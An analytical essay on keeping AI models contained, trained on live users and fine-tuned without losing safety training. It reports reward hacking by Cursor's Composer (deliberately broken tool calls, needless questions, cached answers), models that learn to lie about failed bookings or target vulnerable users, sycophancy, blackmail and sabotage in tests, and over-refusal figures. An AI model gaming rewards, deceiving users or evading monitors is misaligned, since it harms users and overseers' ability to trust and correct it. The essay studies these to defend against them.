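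In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, praises OpenAI for pausing internal use and publishing what went wrong. But he rejects monitoring as a lasting solution if the underlying model still tries to get around its restrictions, because its attempts will improve as its abilities do. On this view, a developer that sees repeated attempts should return the model to training instead of relying on a better monitor. That seems right where the attempts are deliberate and persistent. A monitor's record of such attempts is then a reason to tighten containment again.

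A model's access also does not always increase steadily from training to release. In internal use, it can reach the company's source code and infrastructure, which it would not normally be able to do when customers use it. OpenAI describes this access as a major change in risk. After release, many more people use the model, including some who want to misuse it, but it may have less opportunity to damage the developer's own research or safeguards. A company that treats internal use as a mild form of release could therefore underestimate the risks of its most sensitive stage. It could let employees use the model for ordinary coding first, and allow the model to change monitoring software only much later, if ever.

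OpenAI also installs its classifiers against cyber and biological misuse when it deploys a model internally, before outsiders have access, and configures them as in the public version. Employees can misuse a model too, and their ordinary work can reveal how often a classifier blocks legitimate requests. Work made necessary by large numbers of outside users, such as vetting them and investigating patterns across many accounts, comes later.

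If a developer trains a released model further, the new checkpoint should return to containment until it passes the tests again, because there is less evidence about how it behaves. This is difficult when a product learns from live users, because their conversations are then part of training. A finished model may also need research-level containment if testers switch off its safeguards to see what it can do, as OpenAI did for the July cybersecurity test. Containment should therefore depend on which safeguards are active and how well the developer has tested them, even if the weights are frozen.

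### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose

Other frontier developers also have rules that apply before release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that developers' policies include commitments to halt development if dangerous abilities emerge before suitable safeguards are ready. The policies also specify when to run tests, which may be during training as well as before and after deployment. But a commitment to halt takes effect only once a test has found a dangerous ability, so it doesn't determine what a partly trained model can access during routine training.

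Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, gives more specific evidence about internal use. It describes many of the systems that monitor and restrict AI agents inside the company. METR (2026) reports that David Rein, who later took part in the OpenAI exercise, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in a subset of these systems. He found several new ones, some of which Anthropic has since fixed, and none severely undermined the report's major claims. This is stronger evidence than a policy because Anthropic made claims about a particular model and an outsider tested some of the safeguards behind them.

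Some of the evidence on Google DeepMind comes from a METR study of whether AI agents inside companies could start running copies of themselves or other work without permission. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic all cooperated with the study, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. The study and Rein's work at Anthropic both concern agents that employees already use, so neither is a basis for ranking the companies by how strictly they confine models during training.

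### How much outsiders can check

Most of what the public knows about these rules comes from the companies that wrote them, and a developer may not know where its own safeguards have gaps. OpenAI assumed in its September safety case that containment worked, and Rein and Kaufman needed unusually deep access to internal systems to discover that some monitoring was missing. OpenAI has since said that it fixed every weakness they found that affected its production safeguards, but METR had not evaluated that statement when Reuters published *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026).

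Outside assessment is becoming more regular. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announces that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will examine the company's models and safeguards from inside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they will have less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The difference could matter a great deal, because an assessor who sees only the systems a company selects can test how well a monitor works but may never learn which jobs run without one.

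Even perfect containment has a drawback, because it makes training less like real use. In the September task, OpenAI routed the model's web requests to a stored copy of the web. A model can learn to search and read from stored pages, but it can't learn much from them about a website that changes during a task, a stranger who replies to a message, or a purchase that goes through twice. The developer can simulate some of these events, but the model may then learn habits that work only in the simulation, like the robot that learned to insert a plug with more force than its real arm could apply.

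The model may then first encounter the live internet at internal deployment, when it also gains access to source code and staff messages. If it misbehaves, the developer may struggle to tell which new permission caused the problem, and the damage could spread further than with only one new permission. A developer can reduce this problem by adding permissions one at a time. It could first freeze a checkpoint and let that version read the live web from an isolated machine that holds no passwords or company data. After enough monitored work without a serious failure, the model could send messages or fill in forms on test accounts, and only then work with company code.

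## Updating a product's model from live user behaviour

A developer can avoid the gap between simulated and real use by training a model on real use. In *online reinforcement learning*, the developer updates the model using rewards computed from its own current interactions, here with customers. Customers encounter the model's mistakes while it is still learning, so its safety constraints have to suit training and deployment at the same time.

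Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, has published accounts of how it updates two of them from live user behaviour. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and later renamed it Grok Build, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). Both accounts date from before the purchase.

### Cursor Tab

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit. It runs whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, which in 2025 meant more than 400 million requests a day. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing.

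Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the reward with a simplified version:

- 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts
- −0.25 for a suggestion that the user rejects
- 0 for showing nothing

If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which simplifies to p − 0.25. The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. The full reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on possible jumps to other parts of the code.

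The training method needs data from the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor has to give the new version to users and see which suggestions they accept. One round took one and a half to two hours.

The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a rate 28 per cent higher. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but saw fewer bad ones. If the old acceptance rate was 25 per cent, rejections fell by more than a quarter. A bad suggestion takes a moment of a programmer's attention and changes nothing unless the programmer accepts it, so Tab can learn from live users with few extra limits.

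### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer, a larger Cursor model, can do more damage because it edits files and runs commands as an agent. Cursor first trains it on simulated coding tasks. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes isolated virtual machines that send all internet traffic through a service enforcing rules on each request. Some tools also check the model's inputs more strictly in training than in the finished product, to encourage precision.

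In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks says there is a "much higher minimum bar" with real users than in simulation. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, adds that a model must already be good before live training begins, because people won't use a bad one and so won't provide feedback.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the live cycle as it worked in March 2026:

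1. Cursor serves a checkpoint to users.
2. It collects billions of *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, from their interactions.
3. It converts the users' responses into rewards.
4. It calculates how to adjust all the weights and updates them.
5. It runs the new checkpoint through a set of evaluations to look for significant regressions.
6. If the results are good, it releases the checkpoint and the cycle starts again.

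The whole process takes about five hours. In simulation, Cursor can run many attempts at the same task and compare them, but a live request yields only one, so the rewards are noisy and each update needs a very large batch of data.

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an *A/B test*, which gives different versions to different groups of users and compares the results. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28 per cent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3 per cent.

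A five-hour cycle allows almost five releases a day, so even good evaluations will let some faults through. Suppose one update in 50 introduces a serious fault and the evaluations catch nine out of ten of them. One release in 500 is then faulty, or about one every three and a half months. At the same rates, a company that released monthly would have a faulty release about once every 40 years, although its updates would be larger and so more likely to contain a fault.

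### How Composer exploited its reward

*Reward hacking* means gaining reward in a way the designers did not intend. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in live training.

Composer uses tools to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example in which the model called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the model has a 40 per cent chance of success. Attempting the task has an expected reward of −0.2, while a discarded example effectively earns 0. Tab's reward also gives the model an incentive to hold back, but Cursor intended that one. In Composer's case, users who had asked for work got a failed command. Jackson and colleagues fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples, but they do not explain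 how they noticed it.

In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made. The model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, since it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Such questions can be useful when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many. The editing rate would have dropped sharply if Cursor had not noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate.

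### Whether real users make hacking harder

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, because a model can exploit any fault in how the company collects data or calculates rewards. But they argue that hacking is also more likely to be caught, because real users want to finish their work and object when a model cheats, whereas a simulation gives it a higher score. Each attempted hack therefore becomes a kind of bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a model that earns more of it must be better.

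The argument depends on that condition, which did not hold for either of Composer's hacks. A broken tool call could annoy users, but Cursor was discarding those examples. Cursor says it found the needless questions through a statistic it was monitoring.

Developers can catch hacks in simulation too. Cursor reported in May 2026 that Composer 2.5, when asked to rebuild a deleted feature, recovered part of the answer from a leftover cache file. On another task, it decompiled a program to reconstruct the missing code. Cursor found both hacks with automated monitoring tools.

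Cassano says that a model can sometimes tell that it is in a simulation and use tricks there that it does not use in the product. Live training has the advantage of removing the opportunity for these tricks, because the model trains on real work.

Sometimes, though, real users reward the hack. Users of Meta's chatbot can react to a message with a heart, and they do so about once in a thousand messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict these hearts and added its predictions to a reward that already covered helpfulness and safety. They tested two new versions on live users, with at least a million prompts each. The version that gave hearts a small weight received 9.7 per cent more of them than the original, and the version with a larger weight received 28 per cent more.

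Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so the new versions learned to end conversations. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72 per cent to 2.0 per cent with the small weight and 2.8 per cent with the large one. The version with the large weight sometimes said goodbye in every message. Its helpfulness score fell by 16 per cent, and its safety score also fell. It still won the A/B test because the test counted hearts. The 28 per cent gain amounted to about 280 extra hearts per million messages, which is very little evidence about everyone who left no reaction.

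*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a video recommendation system, makes a claim similar to Cursor's. It argues that user feedback reduces reward hacking because it directly reflects what people prefer. But its live tests measure success by time spent in the app, time spent watching and videos viewed. A system that made people watch more than they wanted to would also do well on those measures.

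Cursor's signals are probably better than hearts or viewing time, because programmers tend to replace code that doesn't work. These signals would still miss several kinds of harm.

Some harms appear too late to show up in the feedback used for training. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a security flaw in that edit may go unnoticed for months. If someone exploits the flaw, the victims may be customers of the programmer's company who have never used Cursor and whose complaints would not reach Composer's training data.

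Some misbehaviour is invisible to the user. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. In one task, a user asked for a booking, and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. The models learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, because users gave negative feedback when they heard about the error. A coding agent might likewise report that it had run tests when it had not. If the programmer believed the report, they would keep the edit and not complain, so both of Cursor's measures of user satisfaction would improve.

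Averages also hide rare accidents. Suppose 10 per cent of requests lead to a dissatisfied follow-up, and a new checkpoint deletes important files in one request out of 10,000. Even if every affected user complains, the rate rises only to 10.01 per cent, a relative increase of 0.1 per cent that would be hard to notice beside an improvement of 3.13 per cent.

Harm to a small group is equally easy to miss. In another experiment by Williams and colleagues, only 2 per cent of the simulated users were easy to manipulate. The model learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged them to do harmful things, such as use drugs, while it treated everyone else appropriately. Such models often scored no worse on standard tests for flattery and toxic language than before training. Because the users were simulated, the experiment can't establish how common this is in real products, but it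 shows that a good average score is weak evidence that no group is being harmed.

Cursor's evaluations cover some of what user feedback misses. CursorBench uses tasks from its own engineers' work, and other tests check how the model interprets ambiguous requests, follows instructions, handles interruptions and writes clean code. One checks that the model doesn't edit code when the user only asked a question. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes no test for security flaws or destructive commands, though Cursor may run some.

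### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. It flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

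Before release, the model did well in most of OpenAI's tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company chose to trust the positive results. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* adds that users of the test version were more likely to return every day, but that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found that it validated users too readily and did too much to keep them talking. The more frequent use that looked like success in the A/B test could equally have been a result of this sycophancy.

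OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was behaving badly, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. The restoration took about 24 hours.

A company updating its model as often as Cursor does could have released nine or ten more checkpoints between that Friday and Sunday, each trained on users' reactions to the one before. If users approve of flattery, each round can make the model more flattering. By the time anyone notices, the previous checkpoint may have the same fault, so the company needs to keep much older ones too.

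### A budget for experiments on users

Live training exposes some users to versions that may be worse than the current one. A company can decide in advance how much worse the service may get. *Bandit* algorithms repeatedly choose among options and observe only the result of the option they chose. A standard bandit algorithm may try many bad options at the start.

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, add a limit. Let μ₀ be the success rate of the default option, μ(s) the success rate of the option served at request s, and α the fraction of success that the company is willing to lose. Then

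μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(t) ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t

must hold after every request t.

Suppose the default succeeds 30 per cent of the time, and the number of successes over 100,000 requests may fall by at most 2 per cent. The default would produce 30,000 successes, so the company can lose up to 600. In the worst case, an untested option always fails, and each request it handles reduces expected successes by 0.3. The company can therefore serve it up to 600 / 0.3 = 2,000 times.

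The company can't serve all 2,000 at the start, because the limit applies at every moment. Each request served by the default adds 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006 to the budget, and each request served by an option that always fails uses 0.98 × 0.3 = 0.294. So the company needs 49 default requests for every experimental one.

Wu and colleagues' algorithm, *Conservative UCB*, makes this calculation for every request. It picks the option with the highest plausible success rate given the data so far. It then works out what the budget would be if this option and those already tried were as bad as the data allow. If the budget would stay at zero or above, the algorithm serves that option. Otherwise it serves the default.

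Good results allow faster experiments. If the new option succeeds in 560 of its first 2,000 requests, the company can be 95 per cent confident that its true success rate is at least about 26 per cent. If so, those trials have used at most about 68 units of the budget, instead of 588, and about six default requests are enough to make up for each further trial. Conservative UCB uses somewhat wider margins because they must hold at every step. The value of α stays the same throughout.

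*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that a budget is harder to keep when actions affect later situations, because going back to the default policy may not rebuild it immediately. For example, if an experimental coding agent leaves a project's code in disorder, the old model then has to work with that code.

The budget also treats all failures as equal. For Tab, 2 per cent of 400 million daily requests is 8 million, which may be acceptable when a failure is a suggestion that the programmer ignores. The same rate would be absurd for an agent that might delete a customer's database, so serious harms need separate limits that good average performance cannot offset. One budget should also cover all checkpoints, because each is a new untested option and a company that renewed the budget with every release could use it up almost five times a day.

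### A cooling system with a narrow range

Limiting the actions of a system that learns in use can protect people even when its latest version is bad. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an early industrial example, a controller in a Google data centre. Every five minutes, it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and chose the settings that would use the least energy within a set of safety constraints.

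An earlier version, from 2016, only made recommendations, which human operators checked and carried out. When Google let the system act without human approval of each action, it deliberately restricted the system to a narrower operating range and accepted smaller energy savings as a result.

The system discarded any action in which it had low confidence. A separate controller at the data centre checked each remaining instruction against its own constraints, and operators could return to conventional rules at any time. Over nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12 to about 30 per cent. Gamble and Gao attributed this to more data and planned to widen the system's limits as the technology matured. The system therefore improved a great deal before anyone relaxed those limits.

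Engineers can specify a safe range for water temperature but not for flattery. A coding agent is somewhere in between, because its developer can't specify good code in advance but can specify which folders the agent may change and which commands need the user's approval. Those limits should be kept outside the model and stay the same through every five-hour update.

### Checks before each release

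Some checks need people and take longer than five hours. A company could send frequent checkpoints only to users who have agreed to test them, and release one to everybody after a full review, perhaps once a week. The test group has to be large because each update needs a lot of data. After withdrawing the sycophantic model, OpenAI planned a similar opt-in phase for some updates.

Before a checkpoint reaches all users, the company should do the following:

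1. **Compare it with an old checkpoint as well as the latest one.** If each release makes the model 0.1 per cent worse, no single comparison will reveal much, but 144 releases in a month will make it about 13 per cent worse.
2. **Test for faults that users can't see or may like.** These include false reports of success, sycophancy, insecure code and destructive commands. The company should also repeat its tests of harmful requests, because further training can weaken a model's refusals.
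3. **Look for sudden changes in behaviour that the reward may have encouraged.** Useful statistics include the share of examples discarded, how often the model edits or asks questions, and how often it ends a conversation.
4. **Examine the worst results and the results for different groups of users.** Reviewers should read a sample of conversations with people who may be vulnerable, with suitable protection for their privacy.
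5. **Let experienced testers block the release.** OpenAI now commits to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or personality, even when the A/B results are good.
6. **Set the failure budget and the stopping rule before the A/B test begins.** The test should last long enough for delayed problems to appear.
7. **Practise restoring an older checkpoint.** The company should know how long this takes and which earlier version it trusts.

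## Fine-tuning a released language model without losing its safety training

A company can weaken a model's refusals without training it on live users. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a released model on medical questions, then on its billing rules, and later on its own software. None of that data concerns weapons or fraud, yet after the third round the model may help with both more readily than it did before fine-tuning.

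### Why new training can undo old training

The weights that help a language model summarise a patient's notes also help determine whether it refuses to explain how to build a bomb. Fine-tuning adjusts those weights to reduce errors on new examples. If none of the examples contains a refusal, nothing in the calculation preserves the model's refusals. Researchers use the term *catastrophic forgetting* when a network learns a new task and gets worse at an old one it no longer practises. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found that training on maths, sentiment labelling or code made two small models answer harmful requests more often, and it treats this loss of refusals as a case of catastrophic forgetting.

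Refusals are easy to lose because they depend heavily on the first few words of a reply. A model that has begun with "I can't help with that" will usually go on to refuse, and one that has begun an answer will usually finish it. Suppose the chance of opening with a refusal is

1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where z measures how strongly the model favours refusing over answering. At z = 3 it refuses 95 per cent of the time. If thousands of new examples all open with an answer, training may lower z for every request, harmful or not. A fall of 2 reduces the refusal rate to 73 per cent, and a fall of 3 reduces it to 50 per cent.

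### What the experiments found

In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on harmless data could unintentionally weaken a model's refusals. The result changed how researchers saw the problem, because screening the training data for harmful content would not prevent this weakening. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) goes further and calls the loss of safety training a structural property of fine-tuning.

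Betley and colleagues found a different problem in 2025, which they called *emergent misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the training examples stated that the insecure code was for a security class. Forgetting can't easily explain this difference, since the code was equally insecure in both cases. The model trained without that explanation still refused most openly harmful requests, so testing only refusals would have missed the change.

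Each finding came from a single round of fine-tuning. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, tested three rounds in a row. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions, with 5,000 examples of each, in all six possible orders. They used *LoRA*, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of corrections to add to them. After each round they gave each model 240 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage answered, averaged over the six orders.

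| Model | Original | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.8 | 23.2 | 29.7 | 33.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 52.1 | 64.3 | 70.8 | 68.7 |

More than half of the damage came in the first round. Llama's refusal rate on harmless requests that merely sound dangerous also fell, from 72 per cent at the start to 12 per cent at the end. This fits the explanation above, that training makes the model more likely to answer any request.

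In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) found a steadier decline when they trained Llama-2-7B on medicine, law, code, finance and science in turn. Their safety score, which averages a model's refusals, truthfulness and freedom from bias, fell from 91.4 to 78.3, 61.5, 43.6, 32.7 and finally 24.9. The absolute scores deserve some caution, because a starting score of 91.4 requires at least 74 per cent on the truthfulness test, which is high for a model of that age and size.

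The loss accumulates, but a company can't predict it from the number of rounds. Llama answered 10 per cent of harmful requests after learning science questions first, but 43 or 52 per cent after learning them last, depending on the order of the other two tasks. A later round can also undo some of the damage. In one order, Mistral's figure fell from 73 to 58 per cent after it learned to code, though no order brought either model back to its original level. Guo and colleagues found that order hardly mattered, with final scores between 40.5 and 44.9, but they used different tasks, and averaging three tests may have hidden some variation.

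Splitting fine-tuning into smaller rounds is not necessarily safer. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also split 5,000 code examples into three successive rounds. Llama's rate of harmful answers rose by 23 points, about the same as after a single round of 5,000. Mistral's rose by 17.5 points, compared with 7 after a single round.

The models in these experiments are small and old by the standards of late 2026. Gemma-2-9B, the most robust of them, went from answering 2.1 per cent of harmful requests to an average of 8.5 per cent. Chan, in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, says that forgetting is less of a problem in larger models because they have more capacity, so new learning interferes less with old. But Guo and colleagues cite a finding by Ji and colleagues that the tendency to revert to pre-training behaviour grows with model size. Chan also reports that when Jack Morris trained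 GPT-OSS-20b, a newer open model from OpenAI, on a small collection of web text, it went back to behaving like a *base model*, one that continues text instead of acting as an assistant. Until someone repeats the multi-round experiments on current frontier models, a company should assume that its own model can lose refusals too.

### Mixing safety examples into each round

The simplest remedy is to keep practising. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added the same 500 safety examples to every round. Of these, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 paired a harmless but suspicious-sounding request with a helpful answer. Training then minimised

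task loss + b × (error on the supplied answers) + a × (distance from the original model's outputs).

The b term trains the model to give the supplied refusals and answers. The a term keeps the model's next-token probabilities close to those of the original model. The table gives percentages after three rounds, averaged over three orders. The easy and hard columns cover two sets of harmless requests that sound harmful.

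| Training | Mistral: harmful answered | Mistral: harmless refused (easy / hard) | Llama: harmful answered | Llama: harmless refused (easy / hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1 | 4.8 / 13.0 | 5.8 | 4.8 / 72.4 |
| Task data only | 69.6 | 2.8 / 3.9 | 38.3 | 3.5 / 11.1 |
| Supplied answers (b = 1, a = 0) | 1.0 | 28.0 / 66.4 | 1.2 | 24.9 / 77.2 |
| Original outputs (b = 0, a = 1) | 46.7 | 7.9 / 18.1 | 4.9 | 4.5 / 74.9 |
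| Both (b = 1, a = 1) | 7.1 | 17.3 / 60.5 | 1.4 | 10.5 / 72.3 |

Supplied answers made both models much safer than they were originally, but Mistral then refused two thirds of the hard harmless requests. Matching the original outputs avoided most of these added refusals. It also preserved the original model's faults, so Mistral still answered nearly half of the harmful requests. Supplied answers are therefore the better choice unless the original model was already safe, in which case matching its outputs is better.

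Neither method noticeably reduced what the models learned. Mistral's code score stayed between 53.2 and 54.1 with every method, including training on task data alone. A company that checked only its task scores would therefore miss the extra refusals caused by the safety examples until its users ran into them.

Changing the mix of examples gives some control over what the model refuses. When the examples had equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, Mistral refused hard harmless requests 11 to 15 percentage points less often, but it also answered harmful ones 1 to 6 points more often. That comparison covered only two orders, but the trade-off may well be worthwhile for a hospital, whose staff ask about overdoses and poisons every day.

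Similar amounts of safety data can produce different results. Guo and colleagues made safety examples 10 per cent of each round's data, close to the 9 per cent in the other experiment. After three rounds, the safety score was 64.8, compared with 43.6 for task data alone, and task performance was 1.8 points lower. After five rounds, the safety score had fallen to 50.9. The difference between the two experiments probably comes from the examples and from what each test measures, so a company should test its own mixture before relying on it.

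### Restricting which weights move

Another approach limits how the new training can change the model. Before each round, Guo and colleagues run 500 safety examples through the model and measure which directions of weight change most affect its responses. They use the same kind of measure as elastic weight consolidation, which helped simulated robots remember earlier tasks. On average, about eight directions per layer account for 90 per cent of the effect. During training, the method removes the part of each update that lies along those directions.

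Suppose an update would move the model 3 units in a direction that matters for safety and 4 units in one that doesn't. Strict removal leaves 0 and 4. A relaxed version keeps a fraction of the 3, with a larger fraction in layers that matter less for safety. After each round the method measures the directions again, because the model has changed. These are the results for Llama-2-7B after three rounds:

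| Method | Safety score | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.4 | 38.2 |
| Task data only | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| EWC | 52.1 | 59.4 |
| Strict removal | 79.6 | 58.3 |
| Relaxed removal | 82.4 | 60.8 |
| Relaxed removal and output matching | 83.7 | 61.1 |
| The same with checks and repairs | 85.2 | 61.4 |

Strict removal raised safety by 36 points, which more than made up for a 4.4-point loss in task performance. Relaxed removal did better on both measures, which is odd because it lets training change the safety directions more. Guo and colleagues do not explain the gain in safety. Skipping the new measurements after each round reduced the full method's safety score by 5.1 points.

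*Safe LoRA*, an older method, compares the released model with the version that existed before its developer trained it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. It treats the difference between their weights as the safe direction. If a fine-tuning correction points too far from that direction, the method replaces the correction with its projection onto it. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado applied this to their models after training. Llama answered 20 per cent of harmful requests instead of 38, but refused 44 per cent of hard harmless requests instead of 11. With the same setting, Mistral answered slightly more harmful requests than without the method. In one order, a stricter setting reduced the share Mistral answered from 77.5 per cent to 50.4, so a company would have to tune the method for each model.

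A company that monitors whether fine-tuning rotates a model's refusal direction still has to test what the model does. Earlier work found that this direction in the model's internal activity largely controls refusal. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured how far fine-tuning rotated it, on a scale where 1 means no rotation. Output matching left Mistral's refusal direction almost unchanged, at 0.98, but Mistral answered 47 per cent of harmful requests. Supplied answers rotated it to 0.72, and Mistral answered 1 per cent. Training on task data alone rotated it about as far, to 0.74, and made Mistral less safe.

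### Checking and repairing after each round

No restriction prevents all loss of safety training, so the full *SafeAnchor* method ends each round with a check. It uses a classifier to measure how often the model refuses 200 harmful requests. If the refusal rate is below 95 per cent of the original model's (below 85.5 per cent, for example, if the original rate was 90 per cent), the method trains the model for 200 more steps on a mixture of safety and task examples, then checks again.

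In tests of different repair lengths, a 100-step repair recovered 1.9 points of safety and a 200-step repair recovered 2.7. Extending the repair to 400 steps recovered only 0.2 more and lowered task performance by 0.4 points. Checks and repairs together raised the final safety score by 1.5 points without reducing the task score. The gain was modest, partly because repairs were rare. Guo and colleagues report two repairs in one place and three in another for the same 15 rounds of training.

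The overall safety score nevertheless fell by 7 per cent in three rounds. The check covers only refusals, so some of the loss may have been in truthfulness and bias, which count towards the score but cannot trigger a repair. A check can also miss weaknesses that appear only under attack. Guo and colleagues used an algorithm to choose strings of characters that might make the model comply, and added them to harmful requests. With the full method, the model still refused 78 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent with safety examples mixed in and 31 per cent with task data alone. These attacks were short, and a determined attacker would do better.

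### Renewing character training before redeployment

Refusal examples cover requests a developer has thought of. *Character training* tries to teach the values and reasons behind the rules, so that the model also behaves well in situations nobody listed. A company could repeat some of this training as the last step before redeploying a fine-tuned model. Putting it last makes sense because Ung and colleagues found, in a two-task experiment that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado cite, that models lost more safety when task training came after safety training than when it came before.

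Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *Teaching Claude Why*. They further trained Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model already in use, and tested it in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of them.

Training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced this only to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the assistant's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and nearly three times as much data brought it to about 1 per cent. Kutasov and colleagues then switched to conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. These achieved the same result with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million.

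The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the relevant part of its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested narrower repairs by having AI agents design extra training to fix ten known failures, such as deception and flattery, one at a time. The best methods significantly reduced each failure and largely preserved general ability. These methods also worked on tests that the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But the agents needed a benchmark for each failure, so this approach can't repair damage that nobody has measured.

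### How well alignment training lasts

A company could do character training once if it carried over to every situation and survived all later training. The advice experiment offers some encouraging evidence that it carries over, because training on conversations about other people's dilemmas changed how the model acted when it had tools and faced a dilemma itself. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories did not focus on blackmail.

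Lindsey (2026), who also works at Anthropic, is less optimistic, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In an example from *Teaching Claude Why*, training directly on dilemmas like those in a test nearly eliminated misbehaviour on that test but did not improve the results of separate audits. The two accounts are compatible if the breadth of the effect depends on the training data. A company can't tell whether its data has a broad or narrow effect until it tests the model in unfamiliar situations.

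OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that a similar method failed. OpenAI trained a model on documents about misaligned AI, which made it less aligned in situations resembling the documents. The effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason, and it did not appear in more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour. Documents about aligned AI had no more effect on those tests. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) obtained a stronger effect with documents about a model's intended values. Two models that then had identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on first.

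There is less evidence about whether safety training survives further rounds of fine-tuning. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that reinforcement learning was itself meant to make the model harmless, whereas a hospital's next round of training would teach something like billing codes. The experiments with three and five rounds are closer to the hospital's case, and in those, safety training wore off unless the researchers protected it.

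### Whether alignment training is too expensive to repeat

Chan objects that reinforcement learning for alignment is a massive, expensive part of building a model, and that developers can't do it repeatedly. This is a serious objection to redoing all of it after every update. Doing so would be impractical for a product updated every five hours, as Cursor's is, and most companies that fine-tune a model never had the original alignment data.

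Maintaining safety takes far less work than creating it. Adding 500 safety examples to 5,000 task examples makes a training round 10 per cent longer. The full *SafeAnchor* method slows each training step by about 18 per cent and adds as much as 22 minutes per round for measurement, checking and repair. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, each repair attempt took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, although the agents needed many attempts to find a good method.

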